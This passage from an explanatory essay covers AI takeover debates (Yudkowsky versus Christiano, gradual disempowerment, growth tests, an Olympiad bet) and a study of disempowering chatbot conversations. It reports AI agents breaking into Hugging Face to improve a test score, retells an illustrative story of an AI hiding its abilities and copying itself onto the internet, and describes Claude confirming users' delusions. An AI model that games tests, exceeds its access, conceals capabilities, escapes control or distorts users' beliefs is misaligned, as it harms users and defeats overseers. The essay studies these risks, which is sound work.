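CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The commission reportedly asked about privacy policies as well as safety incidents and safeguards, so its investigation covers much more than the break-in. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* says Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work in the break-in, which OpenAI had built only for internal research.

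Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the most ambitious response, citing recent hackings by "rogue" models as they called for a permanent ban on superintelligence (Slashdot, *Bernie Sanders Proposes Artificial Superintelligence Ban Amid Rogue AI Hackings*, 2026). Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary, defines superintelligence to include AI that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks, as well as AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. If the government enforced that definition, it would probably stop AI development before AI could run the economy, so the period between automation and loss of control would never begin. The bill would therefore prevent dependence on AI, which is easier than reversing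 it.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress and that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. It had not become law by early December. *Reason* reported in November that Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

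Almost four months passed between OpenAI's announcement and California's lawsuit. At the pace METR has measured, the length of tasks AI can complete roughly doubles in that time. A lawsuit then takes years to resolve. Governments can move faster in an emergency, but the break-in wasn't one, since the agents gained access to five customer datasets and nobody was hurt. A failure that killed people might produce much stronger laws within weeks, so this case can't establish how governments would respond to a worse one. It does show that a clear warning, publicly described as one by the company responsible, can delay the release of stronger models only briefly.

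### A decline without an incident

Unlike the Hugging Face break-in, the process Kulveit and colleagues describe might have no date, victim or company to sue, which makes it harder to organise against. It has nevertheless begun to attract public attention. In October 2026, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced gradual disempowerment to a general audience and quoted one researcher calling it "a civilization-scale problem". The headline suggested that it might be the hardest scenario to stop.

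Jedlička notes that when a company dismisses workers, the political effect depends less on whether AI was responsible than on whether the public believes it was. A backlash could therefore start before AI has taken many jobs, or miss the changes that matter most. For example, campaigners might save jobs in an office where AI already makes all the important decisions.

Gus Skorburg worries less about an AI rebellion than about people reorganising their work around AI. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) argues that current AI agents are too unreliable to take over abruptly, but that developers will make them reliable, mostly by redesigning work to suit them. His example of reliable AI is Waymo, whose driverless taxis began in sunny suburbs with simple road layouts. By June 2026 they had driven more than 270 million miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads.

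If AI becomes as dependable in other jobs as it is at driving Waymo's taxis, fewer failures will alarm people, and bringing human workers back will usually mean accepting worse results. A campaign to replace Waymo's software with human drivers would have to defend the extra injuries. People who wanted to restore human judges, doctors or military planners might face the same difficulty, even if they were right that humans would eventually lose control.

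## What each side would count as evidence

Each side's view leads to predictions about the years before an AI takeover, and some of these can already be checked. The outcome of a takeover would be known too late for the answer to be useful. The table uses Yudkowsky to represent the view that the interval would be short. It marks predictions as "stated" if people made them themselves and "inferred" if they only seem to follow from their views.

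| Observation | Short interval | Christiano | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps in capability | Stated: AI goes from barely managing a task to beating everyone in less and less time | Stated: mostly steady progress, with big jumps where few people are working | Stated: no sudden jump needed |
| Gap between released and unreleased models | Inferred: wide, because the decisive system is inside a laboratory | Stated: no giant project to automate AI research without large effects outside the company | Inferred: narrow, because the AI that matters is the AI people use |
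| World output before powerful AI | Stated: stays on trend until the end | Stated: doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Stated: may grow strongly while serving people less and less |
| Labour share | Inferred: hardly changes before the end | Inferred: falls as AI's output catches up with people's | Stated: drifts towards zero |
| Decisions without human review | Inferred: few needed | Stated: common, with AI checking AI | Stated: more and more common, because firms that insist on review fall behind |

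Most of the entries for Yudkowsky and Christiano date from September 2021, when the two argued about *Takeoff speeds* and, a week later, spent most of a day with Cotra looking for something to bet on. Christiano's view of unreviewed decisions comes from his 2023 talk, and the last column comes from Kulveit and colleagues.

Yudkowsky and Christiano differ less about jumps than the table suggests. Yudkowsky noted that AI took less time to go from decent play to beating everyone in Go than in chess, and he expected these periods to keep shrinking. Christiano also expected them to last years rather than decades. He would count a break in the relation between a model's size and its performance as significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view. But he allowed for perhaps one innovation in each important field that improves performance as much as a tenfold increase in size, so the number of breaks matters.

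The entry on unreleased models is an inference from an illustration that Yudkowsky warned readers not to treat as his forecast. In the story, DeepMind uses an AI internally to help build smaller AIs. A later version improves itself, and the staff give it ten times the computing power while they argue about whether to tell an outsider. It then realises that it should hide what it can do, and builds a hidden version of itself elsewhere on the internet. Customers would see none of this. Yudkowsky was trying to show that an AI can contain nearly all of its successor's technology but have almost none of the successor's effect on the world.

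Christiano's account and gradual disempowerment make similar predictions about the period when AI is spreading. In both, AI makes more of the decisions and people check fewer of them. The accounts differ on whether AI systems eventually seize power, so figures on how many firms use AI can't show which is right. Evidence about the systems' motives would be more useful. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so to get a better test result, which fits Christiano's account, whereas gradual disempowerment doesn't require AI to misbehave in this way.

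Yudkowsky and Christiano had difficulty finding bets because most of the early signs can favour only one side. Yudkowsky accepted that if Tesla were preparing to build a factory that could duplicate itself, including its chips and solar panels, the world would clearly be the one Christiano expected. He could offer few early signs for his own view, because he expected things to look fairly normal until close to the end. Christiano found this frustrating. He argued that if his way of reasoning was going to fail so badly at the end, it ought to fail somewhere sooner, and he offered to bet on almost anything. They also discussed a bet on economic growth, but Yudkowsky could hardly have won it before 2045 unless the world was ending.

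### Why rising AI revenue settles little

How far an observation should change a reader's mind depends on how much more likely it is on one account than on the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI revenue has a 90% chance of doubling next year if Christiano is right and a 75% chance if Yudkowsky is. For a reader who thinks the two equally likely to be right, a doubling would multiply the odds on Christiano by 90/75, or 1.2. The odds would move from even to 1.2 to 1, raising the reader's confidence in Christiano from 50% to about 55%.

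Several good years in a row for AI revenue would be little more evidence than one, because a single investment boom could produce all of them. They also wouldn't help anyone choose between Christiano and Kulveit, who both expect AI revenue to rise.

A year in which revenue failed to double would be more informative. The ratio would be 10/25, and confidence in Christiano's view would fall from 50% to 29%. In 2021, Christiano said he would count slow growth as significant evidence for Yudkowsky, because he was forecasting that AI would grow enormous quite quickly, while Yudkowsky's view was consistent with AI staying small. OpenAI's flat revenue this autumn is a small sign of slow growth, though two months at one company are weak evidence about a whole industry.

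Yudkowsky said he would be surprised to see $10 trillion go into a single AGI project, and guessed that this was perhaps 20 times as likely on Christiano's view as on his own. At that ratio, seeing such a project would raise a reader's confidence in Christiano's view from 50% to about 95%. Yudkowsky thought observers should begin to lean slightly towards Christiano once spending on particular projects passed $50 billion. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. This is only weak evidence for Christiano's view, because Stargate is a plan, its data centres will also serve paying customers, and Yudkowsky had said that a gigantic AGI project would not shock him.

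### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano found one disagreement that would resolve within a few years. In November 2021 they gave their odds on AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Christiano later set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025 would count, provided the AI existed before the contest and worked within its time limits.

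| Prediction | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold by 2025 | under 8% | over 16% |
| AI solves the hardest problem by 2025 | under 4% | no figure |

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that a prediction market on the question had resolved to "yes" and that Christiano had confirmed the result.

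Christiano's other forecast, about the hardest Olympiad problem, held up. His rule for identifying that problem in advance selected problem 6 in most years, and neither model solved problem 6 in 2025. A DeepMind system had solved problem 6 in 2024, but that year the rule selected problem 3, which the system did not solve. This does little to vindicate him, because AI has since proved results far harder than anything in the Olympiad.

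Christiano proposed keeping score in bits, where each bit doubles the odds that the winner's view is right. Yudkowsky had given the medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so he scored one bit. A reader who started with even odds would now give Christiano's view a 33% chance. If no AI had won, Christiano would have scored log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both men had thought a medal unlikely.

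Before the result, Christiano also said that it would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But by October 2023, still before the result, he already gave a 40% chance to AI able to build a Dyson sphere by 2040, so we can't simply apply the planned changes to his beliefs in 2025.

He also explained that the bet would show little, because it mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in and there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Little money had gone into automated theorem proving, and he expects sudden progress in underfunded fields. A gold medal would therefore not contradict his claim that progress is smooth in crowded industries.

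Several commenters thought gold might be easier than it looked. One, a former silver medallist who had served on the jury of a similar contest, estimated that a specialised program could have scored 35 points on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving its hardest problem. The two models that eventually won gold instead wrote their proofs in ordinary language, which makes their result more impressive than the one the commenter had in mind.

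Other people gave the medal higher odds than either man did, which is a better reason for caution. Soon after Christiano's post, one commenter bet against a medal on the prediction market and moved its estimate from 58% to 40%. Another commenter gave 30%. The result is therefore good evidence that Christiano underestimated progress in mathematics, but much weaker evidence that Yudkowsky is right about takeover. Someone optimistic about deep learning could have expected the medal without having any opinion about whether AI will run the economy before it can overpower humanity.

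### What Christiano ruled out

In the September 2021 conversation, Christiano said he did not expect a prototype factory able to build further factories in under two years, or an automated researcher that could do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human input, before world output had doubled in four years. He also ruled out giant "google-automating-google projects" with no big economic effect outside the company. He allowed that such things could happen at the start of the four-year doubling.

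No such factory exists. The automated researcher is much closer. The best public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, and many experiments from 2020 would probably take such a person a few days to repeat. As for companies that automate themselves, METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October. The world economy is still growing at an ordinary rate.

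Christiano can still reply that the four-year doubling is about to begin, though that would require world growth of about 19% a year. If growth stays near 3% while AI takes over research at the leading companies, he will have been wrong about the order of events.

Christiano and colleagues also discussed what would make him think he was living in Yudkowsky's world. He mentioned a large mismatch between what AI looks technically able to do and what it is doing, or AI that seems very smart but adds little value. He warned that both would be hard to define. There was some sign of them in the summer when AI won Olympiad gold while only about 9% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services. By Christiano's standard, this slow adoption counts somewhat in favour of Yudkowsky, although people usually cite it as a reason to expect a gentle transition.

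Christiano's prediction about how developers would improve language models has held up better so far than Yudkowsky's. In 2021 both men thought GPT-3 didn't really understand what was going on, and both expected this to change. Yudkowsky thought the change would take a big architectural innovation, while Christiano thought larger models would be enough, perhaps with a different training objective. Since then, much of the progress has come from larger models and from training them to reason at length. But the leading companies no longer publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders can't rule out an important change of architecture.

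### World growth and the four-year doubling

According to the International Monetary Fund, world output grew by a little over 3% in both 2024 and 2025. At that rate, output grows by about 14% in four years, while Christiano's test requires it to double. The test fails only if output doubles in a single year before it has doubled over four years, and that has not happened. If powerful AI is still fifteen years away, Christiano and Yudkowsky would both expect growth to look ordinary now.

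Ordinary growth counts as evidence only when combined with a date for powerful AI. Kokotajlo argued in a comment on the 2021 debates that if human-level AGI arrived in 2030, then on Christiano's view world output should double in 2029 and should already have doubled between 2025 and 2028. Growth would probably have had to be accelerating already at the time of the comment, and Kokotajlo saw no sign of that. He reported that Christiano had similarly said that AGI within ten years would probably mean a fast takeoff.

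People can resolve this tension in either direction. Kokotajlo says that Christiano and Cotra mostly concluded that AGI was more than ten years away, while he mostly concluded that takeoff would be fast. The five years since have favoured his view, because forecasters now expect powerful AI sooner while the rate of economic growth has not changed.

The next table gives the growth that the test now demands, assuming that output grows by 3% in 2026.

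| First one-year doubling begins | Output must double during | Growth still needed |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 2025–2028 | 37% a year in 2027 and 2028 |
| January 2030 | 2026–2029 | 25% a year from 2027 to 2029 |
| January 2031 | 2027–2030 | 19% a year from 2027 to 2030 |

World output has never grown nearly this fast, so anyone who expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 should expect the test to fail.

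Christiano's prediction will have failed if powerful AI arrives while growth is still ordinary, even if output later doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Output might follow that path because factories and power plants take a long time to build. This would satisfy the wording of the test but wouldn't support his argument, which was that weaker AI would transform the economy before powerful AI existed.

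Kokotajlo also doubted that output was the right thing to watch, because he thought the point of no return with AI would probably come before world output accelerated at all. If so, the output figures that settled the argument would arrive too late to be useful.

### Christiano's second thoughts

Christiano has since become less confident that his test will be met. In a comment under *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%. He expected nearly all fast takeoffs to fall close to the boundary with slow ones, and gave less than 10% to scenarios in which AI leaps ahead with almost no intermediate stage.

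He used a simple model to find the boundary. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is AI's output plus people's, and AI's output triples every year. When AI matches people, the total is twice what people produce alone. A year later AI produces three times as much as people, and the total is four times what people produce alone, so this is the first year in which output doubles. In the four years before it, AI went from almost nothing to matching people, so the total roughly doubled then too. A little growth in people's own output would make that a full doubling, which is enough for the world to pass.

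By the same reasoning, if AI's output multiplies by *k* each year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces 1/(*k* − 2) times as much as people.

| AI's output multiplies each year by | AI's output, compared with people's, when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth in total output over the previous four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 200% | 185% | slow |
| 3 | 100% | 98% | borderline |
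| 4 | 50% | 50% | fast |
| 8 | 17% | 17% | fast |

Todd calculates that the leading AI companies' revenue more than tripled in both 2024 and 2025. If AI's output grew that fast until it rivalled people's, the model would predict a fast takeoff. Very rapid growth in AI revenue could therefore count against Christiano's view under his own test, even though it seems to support him.

Christiano gave reasons to expect a slower takeoff than the model predicts. The most important is that AI and people produce more together than they would separately, because each does what the other does badly. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that one such difference, AI's weakness at long tasks, would by itself make takeoff clearly slow. METR's measurements suggest that this weakness is shrinking fast. Another participant in the discussion thought people and AI would complement each other too little to matter.

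He thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI would generate before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, a slow takeoff would be very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff was slow would depend on how one valued speculative investment in AI. Even at the industry's 2025 growth rate, OpenAI's revenue would take almost three and a half years to reach $10 trillion. The AI 2027 forecasters expect AI to have overtaken human researchers by then.

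The evidence may never clearly favor one side. Christiano thought it fairly likely that some measures of output would show a fast takeoff and others a slow one, depending mainly on how they valued AI research compared with other intellectual work.

### Measuring disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues propose a different set of measurements. For the economy, they suggest tracking the labour share and counting AI's share of output separately from labour's and capital's. They would also track how many major corporate decisions are made mostly by AI, and how much money AI spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely read or watched material comes mainly from AI, and how many people have close relationships with AI systems. Their political indicators include AI's role in courts, policymaking and the security forces, and how complicated laws have become, since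 people may not be able to understand laws that AI writes.

The labour share is the easiest of these to find. Kulveit and colleagues put it at around 60% of American output and call it remarkably stable for over a century. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure, which covers businesses outside farming, was about 54% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The two figures cover different parts of the economy, so they can't be compared directly. Most of the decline in the Bureau's measure happened between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before ChatGPT.

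AI is probably still too small to have moved the labour share much. If all of OpenAI's annualised revenue came directly out of American wages, the labour share of a $30 trillion economy would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points. AI could reduce total pay by more than companies spend on it if it weakened workers' bargaining power, but economists would have trouble separating that effect from the older decline in the labour share. Even a large fall would have more than one possible explanation, because the labour share drops whether the profits go to human shareholders or to AI systems.

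Figures on unreviewed decisions are harder to find. At Google DeepMind, about 12% of code changes go through without a person steering or contributing. This figure covers only one kind of decision, at one of the companies most likely to automate it. Disempowerment also depends on whether people could take back control of such decisions, which a count of them does little to show.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

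The largest study of disempowerment so far looks at individual users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They count a person as disempowered in a situation if the person has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might tell this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into caring less about wildlife, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position.

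Researchers can rarely tell from a conversation what someone values, so the study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings came within one level of a human's. To protect users' privacy, people saw only summaries of groups of similar conversations.

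| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted false beliefs, often acting on them | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| User in a severely vulnerable state | about 1 in 300 |

In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were under surveillance or had a divine mission. Other users sent romantic messages that Claude had written, and then regretted it. The rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort users' beliefs. The study probably misses many cases of real harm, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

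The study also covered more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed, or become more willing to confide in Claude, and the study does not identify the cause.

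Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. They gave lower ratings when they had come to regret what they did, but those who had adopted false beliefs still gave high ratings. This is some evidence that people may not complain while AI is misleading them. It also matters for training, because developers use people's preferences to decide which behaviour to reward. One of Anthropic's models of those preferences, tested on 360 artificial prompts, neither strongly encouraged disempowering answers nor reliably discouraged them.

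Sharma and colleagues suggest how these conversations could affect society as a whole. People will have to compete with others who use AI before they have to compete with AI working alone. If those users let AI's values replace their own and still outcompete everyone else, a growing share of important work will express values that nobody really holds. This is plausible, but the study does not test it. It covers one company's chatbot and analyzes each conversation separately, so it can't show how a person changes over time, let alone an institution. It also doesn't compare the chatbot with the bad advice people get from friends, horoscopes or the internet.

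A deeper problem is that Sharma and colleagues' definition of empowerment leaves out economic and political power. They say that even a prisoner can be empowered, if the prisoner understands the situation and acts on their own values. People who had lost their jobs, their savings and any say in government could therefore score perfectly. Someone who lets Claude write all their love letters could count as disempowered, yet still vote, own shares and go on strike. The study found potential for disempowerment in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development, where AI has already taken over much of the work people used to do.
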